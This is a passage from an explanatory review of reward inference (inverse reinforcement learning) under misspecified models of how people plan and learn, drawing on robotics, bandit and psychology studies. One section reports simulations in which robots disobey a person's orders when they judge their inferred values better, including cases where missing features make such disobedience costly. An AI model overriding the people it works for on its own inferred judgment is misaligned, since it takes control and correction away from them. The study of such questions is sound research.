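The exact planner's low accuracy is partly an artefact of ties. Several moves are often equally good, and a prediction counts as wrong if it picks a different one from the demonstrator's. But ties can't explain the last row. Without the optimal starting point, the observer had no basis for separating the part of the behaviour that came from values from the part that came from the planner. It found a combination that predicted well even after the walls had moved, but the reward function was almost useless on its own.

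This experiment measured the effect described in the argument about 99 days of boring work, and the wrong account made better predictions by at least nine points. A designer who chose among these observers by how well they predicted, even in new environments, would have picked the only one that had learned nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Later attempts

*Supervised Reward Inference* infers rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, and comes close to the maximum possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. This suggests that much of the shortfall in their results came from having to search for rewards through an inaccurate planner. Supervised Reward Inference also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations. It needs known rewards, which a simulation supplies, but with people the researchers would again have to decide how far to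 trust what volunteers say they want.

Another approach infers rewards from imperfect people without a specific model of their errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators of differing skill. For each one, it uses linear constraints like those of Ng and Russell to find every reward function consistent with her behaviour. It then keeps only the reward functions consistent with every demonstrator's behaviour. Adding demonstrators should narrow the answer most when they make different kinds of errors, so if everyone procrastinates like Alice, another procrastinator should add little.

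Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied a partly learned planner to real people. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing data from 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and a set of planners that look different numbers of steps ahead, then learns which planner best matches a person in each situation. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the road task and 71.8% in the highway task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

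Kim and colleagues also report that the rewards their method inferred were consistent with those from the standard method. The better planner therefore improved the predictions but did not much change the conclusion about what people wanted. The standard method may have inferred the values correctly, or both methods may share an error. Shah and colleagues could have settled this question by checking the true rewards, but nobody knows the true rewards for the 99 people in these experiments.

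### Whether uncertainty protects the observer

An observer who cannot be sure which model is right might consider several and act cautiously as long as they conflict. This worked in Alice's case because the true model, hyperbolic discounting, was among those considered. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the true model is missing.

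In these simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. She is Boltzmann-rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. One robot always obeys. Another infers the weights from her orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value. If its model is right, the inferring robot gets at least as much value on average as the obedient one, and it gets more when she makes mistakes, which it can do only by sometimes disobeying her.

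The inferring robot can keep a full posterior over the weights and act on the average, or it can act on the single set of weights that best fits the person's orders. Using the full posterior is optimal if the robot's model is right. But Milli and colleagues proved that the actions of a robot using the full posterior can change if it is wrong about how reliably the person chooses. If it assumes her orders are nearly random, it stays close to its prior, and if it assumes they are nearly perfect, it lets a few orders override the prior. For a robot that uses the best fit, the same mistake only rescales the weights and doesn't change its actions. The robot that stays uncertain about her values is therefore more vulnerable to this error in its model of her behaviour.

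Missing features do more harm. Suppose a robot waiter assumes a customer cares only about the price and volume of her drink, and both rise in equal steps from small to medium to large. No weights on those two features make the medium the single best choice, so if she orders a medium because it fits her car's cup holder, the robot never brings her one. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that lacked some relevant features disobeyed more often than it should have and could end up earning less than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but it still did better than the obedient robot and eventually learned the right weights.

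They conclude that designers should err on the side of a richer model. This is sound advice for features, because the orders eventually show that the irrelevant ones carry no weight. It applies to the planner only up to a point, because Mindermann and Armstrong showed that an observer that considers every planner equally likely learns nothing about values, however long it watches.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot that uses the best fit should refuse a person's first order only if no possible weights would make that order the best choice. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed that order if it had come first. If it would often have refused, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features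 were missing and just as well when they weren't.

The test can detect only behaviour that no set of values would explain. If Alice told the robot each morning to leave her paper until tomorrow, every order would make sense for someone who didn't care about the paper. The test would detect nothing wrong, and the robot would infer that she doesn't care about it.

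## Simulated demonstrators who are still learning

Alice put off her paper in the same way every morning, so one rule described all nine days. A person who is still learning what she likes has no fixed policy. In the two-café example, an observer that ignored this inferred a preference that did not exist. Ignoring learning can also lead an observer to infer the opposite of a real preference.

### An early try that looks like a preference

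The numbers in this illustration are invented. Option A is worth 1.0 to a woman and option B is worth 0.6, but she has tried neither and expects 0 from both. She learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5 and follows the Boltzmann rule with an inverse temperature of 5. Her first choice is a coin toss, and it happens to be B. Her expectation of B rises to 0.3 while her expectation of A stays at 0, so the probability that she picks B again is

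1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.3)) ≈ 82%.

After trying B twice, she expects 0.45 from it and picks it 90% of the time. After nine tries, she expects 0.60 and picks it 95% of the time. She expects nothing from A, and B keeps turning out better than that, so she has little reason to try A, even though she would like it more.

Suppose she chooses B nine times in a row and then A. An observer that assumes she knows both values infers that B is better by ln(9)/5, or about 0.44, when it is actually worse by 0.4. About 29% of people with these settings would choose B in at least nine of their first ten choices.

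An observer with the right learning model, by contrast, learns nothing about A from the ten choices. The demonstrator had never tried A before her tenth choice, so none of the ten could depend on what A is worth to her, and they are equally probable whether it is worth 0.1 or 10. They do provide evidence about B, because they are about 13 times as probable if B is worth 0.6 as if B is worth 0. Her eleventh choice is the first that can provide evidence about A. She picks A again with a probability of 38% if it is worth 1.0, but only 8% if it is worth 0.2.

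A much longer record would correct the first observer's inference. Before the demonstrator first tries A, she has about a 1 in 21 chance of picking it on each choice, but once she knows both options well, she picks it 88% of the time. The risk of inferring a reversed preference is therefore mainly with short records or with people who have only just started learning.

### What it costs to ignore learning

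Researchers usually study this problem with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A bandit is a set of options, each of which pays out at random from its own fixed distribution. The learner sees the payouts, but the observer sees only which option she picks. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, simulated learners with four options, each of which paid either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. They used five learning rules:

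- Epsilon-greedy learners pick the option with the best average so far, except for an occasional random choice.
- Win-stay, lose-shift learners repeat an option that has just paid out and otherwise switch at random.
- Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- The upper-credible-limit rule, which other researchers have used as a model of people, favours options the learner is still unsure about.
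- The Gittins index is close to the best possible strategy.

The observer saw five choices and calculated a posterior over the four payout probabilities. When it knew the learning rule, its posterior density at the true values was 1.02 to 2.6 times its prior density. When it assumed that the learner already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped, this ratio was only 0.74 to 0.79 for three of the five rules, so seeing the choices made its estimate worse. Even an observer with exactly the right model may learn almost nothing from five choices, as the ratio of 1.02 for Thompson sampling shows.

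Chan and colleagues then let a robot act on what it inferred. In each round the person asks for an option, the robot picks that option or another one, and the person sees the payout. If she already knows what she wants, her random slips cancel out over time, so the robot can pick whatever she has asked for most often and make only a finite number of mistakes on average. The same strategy can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose she knows what one option is worth, is unsure about the other, and always asks for whichever looks better so far. One unlucky result can put her off the uncertain option even if it is the better one. She then keeps asking for the familiar option, the robot keeps picking it, and neither of them gets the evidence that would correct her mistake.

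A robot that accounts for a person's learning can try a neglected option for her. In one version of the task, the robot either acted itself or let the person act. Robots trained with learners first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched what she picked and settled on the option she seemed to favour. Robots trained with people who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

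A person who learns well is not always easier to help than one who learns badly. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy alone, because the learner abandons even a good option after one unlucky result. But the robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last try paid out. With the robot's help, these learners received 3.5 fewer payouts over 50 rounds than the best option would have given them, close to the shortfall of 3.2 for the best unassisted learners.

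### Half-trained pilots

The results from Lunar Lander look more reassuring. Hong and colleagues produced half-trained pilots by stopping their training after various fractions of the rounds that a near-optimal pilot needed. The observer assumed that every pilot was near-optimal, and its error grew less than proportionally as the pilots' choices diverged from that model.

This is a mild test of what happens when the observer ignores learning. Hong and colleagues froze each pilot before the observer watched it, so the standard assumption of one fixed policy held for every recording. A partly trained pilot was also rewarded throughout training for landing on the right pad. It may fly badly, but training makes it better at reaching a goal that its reward already specifies. The woman choosing between A and B, however, is still finding out which she wants, and her choices can consistently favour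 the wrong one. A harder test would let the pilots keep learning during the recording and offer them two pads, the better of which they had not yet found.

### What the timing of choices reveals

A demonstrator's learning can also help the observer. Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". If a person always chooses optimally, the observer can't tell how much worse the other options are, but someone who is still learning gives up on much worse options quickly and on slightly worse ones slowly. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed how to estimate the options' values from this timing.

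Their simplest case is successive elimination. The learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls too far below the best average. With T choices in total, and after n tries of each option, the learner allows each average a margin of error of

C = √(2 ln T / n),

and drops an option when it trails by 2C. On the last try before an option is dropped, the gap was still less than 2C, and straight afterwards it was at least 2C. The observer can therefore estimate the gap as 2C without seeing any payouts. In a run of 10,000 choices, an option dropped after 200 tries is worse by about 0.61, and one that lasts for 800 tries is worse by about 0.30.

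A similar method works for upper-confidence-bound learners, who always pick the option with the highest average plus margin of error. When such a learner switches between two options, the options' totals must be nearly equal, so the difference in margins gives the difference in value. If the observer doesn't know how wide the learner makes her margins, it can still recover the gaps in value up to a common scale, such as that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

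Guo and colleagues also proved that no method can have an expected error much below 1/√n for an option the learner tried n times (their bound includes a factor of 1/16). Better learners' values are therefore harder to infer, because they try inferior options less often. The most efficient learners try an inferior option a number of times proportional to ln T, where T is the total number of choices, so increasing T from a thousand to a million lowers this limit on the error by only 29%.

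The method depends heavily on knowing the learning rule. Some learners try options at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever did best. Their early choices don't depend on the payouts, so the observer can learn which option did best but not by how much. Guo and colleagues also considered an estimate that uses only the number of times a learner tried each option, without assuming a particular rule. The error of this estimate does not shrink as the record gets longer.

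Guo and colleagues tested their approach on simulated searches for the best way to charge a battery, partly based on real experimental data. With 20 charging protocols, the estimates of battery lifetime improved as the search went on. Knowing the learning rule is realistic here because engineers choose the search algorithm, but nobody chooses a person's learning rule. Guo and colleagues also note that people vary their choices at random, which the two methods do not allow for.

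### Learners who improve in small steps

In bandit tasks, choices have no later consequences to plan for. For tasks where they do, Jacq and colleagues proposed a setting called "Learning from a Learner" in 2019. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes it, the observer has a sequence of the learner's policies, with recorded behaviour from each, and looks for a reward function that explains every change from one policy to the next. This requires a rule for how the learner updates her policy. The 2020 paper assumes that she follows the gradient, adjusting her policy in the direction that increases her expected reward fastest.

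With two options, this is easy to work through. Let θ be the logarithm of the odds that she picks B, and p the probability that she does. A gradient step with learning rate α changes θ by

α p(1 − p)(R_B − R_A).

Suppose she starts at 50% and A is better by 0.4, as before. With α equal to 1, θ changes by 0.25 × −0.4 = −0.1, so the probability of B falls to 47.5%. An observer that knows α can divide that change by 0.25 and recover the gap of −0.4 exactly. An observer that assumes a fixed policy would see choices split almost evenly and infer almost no preference.

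*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses a version of this rule called REINFORCE, in which the learner estimates the gradient from the rewards she receives. It also assumes that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it and sees every state and action. The example shows why the rate has to be small. After a choice of B, REINFORCE raises θ by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and after a choice of A it lowers θ by 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. The average of the two changes is the correct −0.1, but each step moves her towards whichever option she has just tried, so she follows the gradient only over many small steps.

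### How much an observer can learn without knowing the rule

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer could infer from weaker assumptions. They began with a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. They proved that in general an observer can learn only which action such a learner prefers. In their proof, a learner picks the first option every time. She has no regret whether that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the options are equally good, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart however long they watch.

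The sizes of the rewards can be recovered if the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule and her estimates approach the truth quickly enough that the sum of her errors over all her choices grows more slowly than the number of choices. In that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula to convert the overall frequency of each choice into a reward. With two options, this is the same ln(9)/5 calculation that reversed the woman's preference after ten choices. The method eventually works because her early choices become a vanishing share of the record. The upper limit on its error is higher when she rarely picks one of the options.

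This guarantee doesn't cover the standard psychological model of learning, the delta rule with a fixed learning rate, when outcomes vary. The learner's expectations then never settle. If the woman's learning rate is 0.5 and the value she gets from an option varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, her expectation of it will keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The sum of her errors then grows in proportion to the number of choices, which is too fast for the guarantee to hold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume fixed rewards and leave random ones as an open question.

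Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, tried to recover the learner's current beliefs about the rewards rather than the true rewards. They argue that, without further information, these beliefs are the only reward-related quantities that can be learned from her actions. In the illustration, an 82% chance of picking B means that she expects 0.3 more from B than from A. This gap is exactly right as an estimate of what she expects at that moment, and is wrong only if the observer treats it as the difference in what the options are worth to her.

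Petriconi and colleagues model learners who pick option a with probability

q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a),

where μ_a is the learner's estimate of the option's value, σ_a is her uncertainty about it, v is a known function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. Her uncertainty depends only on what she has tried, so an observer that knows her starting uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards can calculate it. It can then undo v and work out the gaps between her estimates.

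An observer can't estimate a learner's choice probabilities from a single choice. In one experiment, the simulated learners made 500 to 2,000 choices before each update so that the observer could estimate these probabilities from how often they chose each option. A person who updates after every choice doesn't provide enough choices between updates to do this. The method also stops working once the learner has settled on a favourite option.

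### When the observer assumes the wrong learning rule

All these methods replace the assumption that a person has finished learning with an assumption about how she learns, which can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues tested this by pairing each of their trained robots with every kind of learner. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds.

| How the person learns | Robot trained on the right rule | Robot trained on people who know the values | Best result with a wrong learning rule | Worst result with a wrong learning rule |
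|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | −0.11 | −2.20 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.66 | −1.53 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +2.51 | −1.19 |

(Learners who used the Gittins index did worse with every robot, including the one trained on them, because they had almost nothing to gain.)

Assuming some kind of learning usually did better than assuming none, but epsilon-greedy learners were worse off with every robot that had the wrong learning rule. The robot trained on epsilon-greedy learners helped all four groups, while the one trained on the near-optimal Gittins learners harmed three of them. Part of the harm may come from the robots being neural networks trained on only one kind of learner each.

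Petriconi and colleagues proved that the error in the beliefs their method infers is at most a multiple of the mismatch in choice probabilities, plus the mismatch between the beliefs that the two learning rules produce. When they used the wrong function v, the error persisted but stayed bounded. This experiment tested only a wrong choice rule, since both learners updated their beliefs in the same way. They also kept only the runs in which the two sets of choice probabilities always differed by less than 0.2.

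Mistaking one learning rule for another may do little harm if both respond to outcomes. After one try of B, the woman in the illustration expects 0.3 from it, and so would a Bayesian learner whose initial uncertainty about each option equals the noise in the outcomes. Their expectations differ most after four tries, when the Bayesian expects 0.48 and she expects 0.56.

The mistake is more serious if the observer assumes a rule that responds to outcomes but the person's rule does not. Suppose the observer expects exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, but watches the delta-rule learner go from a 50% to an 82% chance of picking B. Her θ has risen by 1.5, so the observer divides by 0.25 and concludes that B is better by 6.

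Exact gradient steps depend on the rewards of both options, but her choices had depended only on B's reward because she had not yet tried A.

Perseveration is the tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcomes. In a second example, also with invented numbers, A and B are both worth 0 to a different woman, as she expected, so she has nothing to learn. Out of habit, she repeats her last choice 82% of the time. Like the first woman, she happens to choose B nine times and then A. An observer that allows only for the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5, attributes the repetition to continuing rewards from B. Its best estimate is that B is worth 0.43 to her.

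The observer can hardly tell from the fit that its model is wrong, because her record has a probability of 1.6% under the delta rule with the best-fitting value for B and 1.8% under the habit model. If habit then keeps her on A for a while, the observer will raise its estimate of A too. A long record could separate the two explanations, because a learner returns more often to options that have paid off, while habit makes every option equally likely to be repeated. But the observer can compare them only if its model includes habit, and none of the five rules in Chan and colleagues' simulations repeats choices regardless of outcome. Estimating how much of people's repetition is habit requires fitting models to real choices.

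## Learning models fitted to people's choices

The woman who repeated her last choice out of habit looked almost the same as someone learning that option B was good. The observer didn't know what reward B had given her. Psychologists usually know the rewards because they hand out the points or money in their experiments, so they can ask which learning algorithm would produce people's choices from those rewards.

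### Inferring how someone learns when the rewards are known

A psychologist first chooses a learning algorithm, most often the delta rule combined with Boltzmann choice, and then finds the learning rate and inverse temperature that make the recorded choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood.

Suppose a person expects 0 from both options. She chooses A and wins 1, chooses A again and gets 0, then chooses B. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3, her three choices have probabilities of 50%, 65% and 38%, which multiply to about 12%. With a learning rate of 0.8, the second probability rises to 92% and the product to about 18%. Her choices are therefore about 1.4 times as likely under the higher learning rate. A computer does the same calculation for hundreds of choices and many combinations of settings.

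Psychologists then compare models. A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so they add a penalty to its score for each one. The two usual scores start from −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood. For every adjustable number, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of choices. Psychologists select the model with the lowest score.

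Psychologists who fit learning models to people's choices assume the rewards are known and infer the behavioural model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the same inference with different unknowns, since it assumes the behavioural model and infers the rewards. In both cases, a wrong assumption distorts the result.

The psychologist's assumption about rewards is also weaker than it looks. As in IRL, rescaling the rewards affects choices in the same way as rescaling the inverse temperature. A low fitted inverse temperature could therefore mean that someone chooses erratically or that she doesn't care much about points.

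### Subjects whose learning rate changes

In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) tested what happens when the assumed learning algorithm is nearly right. Their simulated subjects used the delta rule, but some learned faster after a surprisingly large error. Earlier experiments had found that many people do this, to varying degrees. Nassar and Gold then fitted a model with one fixed learning rate and one inverse temperature.

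The simulations used two tasks. In the estimation task, the subject predicts the next number in a series. The numbers vary around an average that occasionally jumps without warning. In the four-choice task, the subject picks one of four targets to win money, and each target's chance of paying out also changes without warning.

In both tasks, the fitted learning rates were too high. Jumps were rare and the more adaptive subjects learned slowly the rest of the time, so their typical learning rates were lower, but their fitted learning rates were higher. Nassar and Gold attribute this to the short periods of fast learning, which influence the fit more than the long periods of slow learning.

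An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a subject makes 19 errors of 10 units and corrects a tenth of each, then makes one error of 100 after a jump and corrects nine-tenths of it. Her average learning rate is 0.14. The fixed rate that best fits her corrections by least squares is 0.77, because least squares weights each trial's learning rate by the square of the error. That rate predicts a correction of 7.7 after each small error, but she makes a correction of 1.

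A fixed-rate model can only treat such mismatches as random choice, so the fitted inverse temperatures were too low. A researcher would conclude that the adaptive subjects explored more or chose more carelessly than they did. An IRL observer with the same learning model and the correct inverse temperature would instead tend to underestimate how much the subjects cared about the money.

Nassar and Gold's estimates of inverse temperature were again too low when they made the reverse mistake and fitted a fully adaptive learning model to subjects who adapted less or not at all. Using a more sophisticated model therefore doesn't prevent this error if the person's learning is simpler than the model.

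The standard measures of fit did not reveal the problem. The fixed-rate model beat random choice by AIC and BIC for every kind of subject, and the confidence intervals were about as narrow for the wrong estimates as for the right ones. An exploratory subject with a fixed learning rate could get about the same score as a careful subject with a highly adaptive learning rate, although only the first subject's estimates were correct.

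### Why one task exposed the fault

Nassar and Gold then tested how well the model predicted the trials just after a jump, where adaptive and fixed learning differ most. In the estimation task, the fit was clearly worse on those trials for all but the least adaptive subjects. When they refitted the model without those trials, the learning rates and inverse temperatures changed sharply. In the four-choice task, neither test gave much sign that the model was wrong, even though its estimates were just as misleading.

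In the estimation task, the subject reports her expectation as a number on every trial. Dividing the change in her prediction by her last error gives her learning rate on that trial, without any fitting. A choice among four targets gives much less information. If a target she valued at 0.8 stops giving rewards, her expectation might fall to 0.1 or to 0.4, and either way she would probably switch to another target she values at 0.5. Changes in the learning rate were also slower and more variable in the four-choice task, so there was no particular trial on which to look for them.

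Nassar and Gold recommend designing tasks that measure the quantity of interest directly. This works well for expectations about numbers on a screen. It helps less with values, because Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also applies to what people say they want.

### Habit mistaken for optimism

Many experiments have found that people learn more from wins than from losses. When people also see what the rejected option would have paid, they seem to learn more from whatever supports their choice, which psychologists have called confirmation bias. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, asked whether perseveration could produce the same pattern.

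A habit of repeating choices can be mistaken for a low learning rate for losses, because both make people repeat choices. Someone who sticks with an option after a loss may have learned little from it, or may just be repeating herself. If the fitted model has no term for habit, it can only account for the repetition with a low learning rate for losses. Sugawara and Katahira confirmed this with simulated subjects who learned equally from wins and losses but had a habit of repeating choices. They also found the opposite error: fitting a model with a habit term but only one learning rate indicated a habit in subjects who had none.

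Their solution was a hybrid model with separate learning rates for wins and losses and a "choice trace" for each option. The trace moves towards 1 when the person picks the option and towards 0 when she doesn't, whatever the outcome. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B))),

where Q is the learned value, C is the trace and φ is the strength of the habit. In the simulations φ was 1.5. If only the last choice counts, a person who values both options equally would then repeat it 82% of the time, like the woman in the earlier example.

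Sugawara and Katahira fitted this model to data from 143 people who did the task online and to two older data sets, one from Palminteri and colleagues and one from Niv and colleagues. The table gives the bias found under each model and its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no bias.

| Data | People | No habit in the model | Habit based on the last choice | Habit based on several choices |
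|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, chosen outcome shown | 143 | Wins count more (p < 0.001) | Wins count more (p = 0.03) | No clear bias (p = 0.59) |
| Online, both outcomes shown | 143 | Confirmation bias (p < 0.001) | Confirmation bias (p < 0.001) | No clear bias (p = 0.36) |
| Palminteri, chosen outcome shown | 20 | Wins count more (p = 0.03) | No clear bias (p = 0.19) | No clear bias (p = 0.88) |
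| Palminteri, both outcomes shown | 20 | Confirmation bias (p < 0.001) | Confirmation bias (p < 0.001) | Weaker confirmation bias (p = 0.03) |
| Niv, chosen outcome shown | 16 | Losses count more (p = 0.008) | Losses count more (p = 0.008) | Losses count more (p = 0.012) |

Palminteri and colleagues had tested for habit and rejected it, but their model of habit included only the previous choice. Including several past choices removed most of the bias. Sugawara and Katahira conclude that the Palminteri data do not support unequal learning rates. This goes slightly too far, because some confirmation bias remained when people saw both outcomes. In the Niv data, the bias remained and there was almost no habit. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that this task weakened habit by sometimes forcing people's choices, or that its mix of safe and risky options encouraged unequal learning. Whether people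 learn more from wins may therefore depend on the task.

The choice of model changes what a researcher concludes about a person's expectations. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Someone with a learning rate of 0.5 for wins and 0.2 for losses comes to expect about 0.71 on average. Someone with equal learning rates and a strong habit expects 0.5. A helper who mistook the second person for the first would think the second person was overoptimistic and might try to correct a belief she doesn't hold.

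A person may also seem to ignore losses because she doesn't mind them much. Suppose a loss is worth −1 to someone who expects 0 and has a learning rate of 0.2 for losses. One loss lowers her expectation by 0.2. It would do the same to someone with a learning rate of 0.4 who minds losing half as much, so that a loss is worth −0.5 to her. Their expectations would differ after a long run of losses, when the first person would expect −1 and the second −0.5. But a researcher who fixes the value of a loss in advance can only explain the behaviour by a low learning rate for losses.

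### Reward learning without learned values

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people in such tasks use the delta rule at all. She analysed seven data sets with a total of 594 participants, who had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. The usual model for this task combines two processes. Working memory stores the right key after a single trial but forgets quickly and can hold only a few pictures. A delta-rule process is slower and does most of the learning when there are too many pictures to remember.

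Collins tested this model by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. If a person has already pressed one of them twice and the other once, the delta rule makes her less likely to press the first one again. People followed this pattern in small blocks. But in four of the five data sets with blocks of six pictures, people's past mistakes no longer seemed to affect which wrong key they pressed in those blocks. Late in learning, participants in two data sets tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often.

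No combination of working memory and a delta-rule learner reproduced this, even when the delta-rule learner ignored all negative feedback. Working memory still helps a little in large blocks, so people should still have avoided their old mistakes, and something else must have pushed them back towards them.

Collins then estimated the value of the feedback "incorrect" in the slow process, on a scale where "correct" was worth 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, "incorrect" was also worth 1. Suppose the strength of a wrong key is 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.1. After the feedback "incorrect", an ordinary delta rule lowers the strength to 0.30, but the slow process raises it to 0.40, just as it would after "correct".

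An IRL observer who took that number at face value would conclude that part of the person likes being wrong as much as being right. Collins instead concludes that the slow process is a habit, which strengthens the tendency to press whatever key the person pressed, and doesn't represent value. Collins's interpretation is more sensible, partly because the same people avoid errors they can remember. But it depends on Collins's prior assumption that people want to answer correctly.

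Her simulations also show how a habit could be mistaken for reward learning. On its own, the habit process performs at chance. But when working memory leads a person to choose the better option often enough, that choice becomes a habit, and the person's choices come to resemble those of a delta-rule learner. Most two-option tasks can't distinguish habit from reward learning, because they have only one wrong option.

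The result also held in a version with unreliable feedback, although only 34 people took part. Collins notes that a model with all three processes can reproduce the pattern of errors, even though it fits worse. She also notes that some untested form of reinforcement learning might explain the data. In some earlier experiments, people's choices in a later test without feedback did look like the result of reward learning. Her evidence against the usual model of this task is strong, but it doesn't show that people never learn values from rewards.

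### When people misunderstand the task

Psychologists have used the two-step task to separate two kinds of reward learning. As *Active inference and the two-step task* describes it, a person first picks one of two options. Each option leads to its own pair of second-stage options with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise to the other pair. The person then picks from that pair and either gets a reward or doesn't.

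Suppose she picks A, a rare transition takes her to the pair that usually follows B, and she wins. A model-free learner repeats whatever came before a win, so she picks A again. A model-based learner plans with her knowledge of the transitions, so she switches to B, which is more likely to take her back to the pair where she won. Studies have repeatedly found a mixture of the two patterns, and many psychologists concluded that both learning systems operate in parallel.

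Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, offer another explanation. A person who plans but misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of the two. For example, she might think that the rare transition was a permanent change and that A now leads to the pair where she won, so she would plan to pick A again. The paper's simulations showed that researchers could easily misclassify such planners as partly model-free.

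According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers came to this idea by accident. They had found effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain, and suspected that participants were confused. They replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave physical reasons for the transitions. On average, the 45 people who did the new versions of the task behaved much more like pure planners, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

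Other results leave the dispute open. Medical Xpress (2022) reported an experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues in which only a small minority of 200 people began to plan after long experience with a similar task. Explaining how the task worked made a clear difference, which supports the view that understanding matters. But when other researchers gave the story-based instructions to 59 people, they still found a mixture, even after leaving out those who had misunderstood the instructions. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also showed that small changes to the task's design can make purely model-free learners produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning.

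The important case for inferring values is the person who picks A again after a rare win. An observer who assumes that she understands the task and plans ahead may infer that she doesn't much want the prize, because she chose the option less likely to lead back to it. But if she has misunderstood the transitions or simply repeats what worked, her choice is evidence that she does want it. Her choice is ambiguous in the same way as the walk to the closed café, even though the experiment was designed to remove ambiguity.

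### A decision rule that looked like self-control

A researcher can correctly model how people learn and still be wrong about how they choose. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Vassena and colleagues in which 22 people chose between two pairs of pictures. The participants had already learned what each picture was worth, from €0.10 to €0.80. They had 750 milliseconds to choose a pair, and then received the value of one of its pictures, picked at random.

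Vassena and colleagues used a drift diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. Their fits suggested that people lowered the threshold when the two options were close in value. The researchers interpreted this as a form of control, in which people push themselves to respond to a hard choice before time runs out. They also used the model to interpret brain scans.

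Ritz and colleagues reproduced the result with the original model, but it predicted far more very slow responses than people made. They then let the threshold fall during every trial at a rate that didn't depend on the options, as other researchers had found in tasks with deadlines. They also included the total value of the options and allowed people to give unequal weight to the two pictures in a pair. The new model fitted much better, and the effect of difficulty changed direction, with harder choices now tending to go with higher thresholds.

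Hard choices take longer, so if the threshold falls with time, people make hard choices at a lower threshold than easy ones. A model whose threshold is fixed over time can only fit this by giving hard choices a lower threshold from the start, which produced the original result.

Even in the improved model, people appeared to lower the threshold when the options were worth more in total. Ritz and colleagues therefore tried a different type of model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and suppresses evidence for the other. This model fitted better still, and in it more valuable options speed up the process without changing the threshold. When they fitted the drift diffusion models to choices simulated from it, they found both threshold effects, although the simulation included neither.

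The unequal weights matter most for inferring values. People gave the better picture in each pair about five times the weight of the other. With those weights, a pair worth 80 and 10 cents counts as about 68 cents and beats a pair worth 50 and 50, even though it pays less on average (45 cents against 50). They may have enjoyed the chance of a big win, or they may not have had time to look at both pictures. Ritz and colleagues favour the second explanation, limited time and attention. A helper choosing for them would pick the 80 and 10 pair if they liked the gamble, and the 50 and 50 pair if they were rushed.

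### Learning the algorithm from data

In all these cases, researchers had left something out of the model. One remedy is to have a flexible program find the learning algorithm. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted very small neural networks to the choices of individual animals and people. After each choice, the network updates a few internal numbers based on the action and its outcome, then uses them to predict the next choice. The delta rule does the same, but the network can learn almost any form of update.

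Ji-An and colleagues tested networks on three tasks, with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people. In every task, networks with as few as two to four internal numbers predicted unseen choices better than all the standard models of the same size. The best networks had between 5 and 20 internal numbers. They describe the gains as statistically reliable but in some cases "numerically modest", so the standard models already capture much of what is predictable in these tasks.

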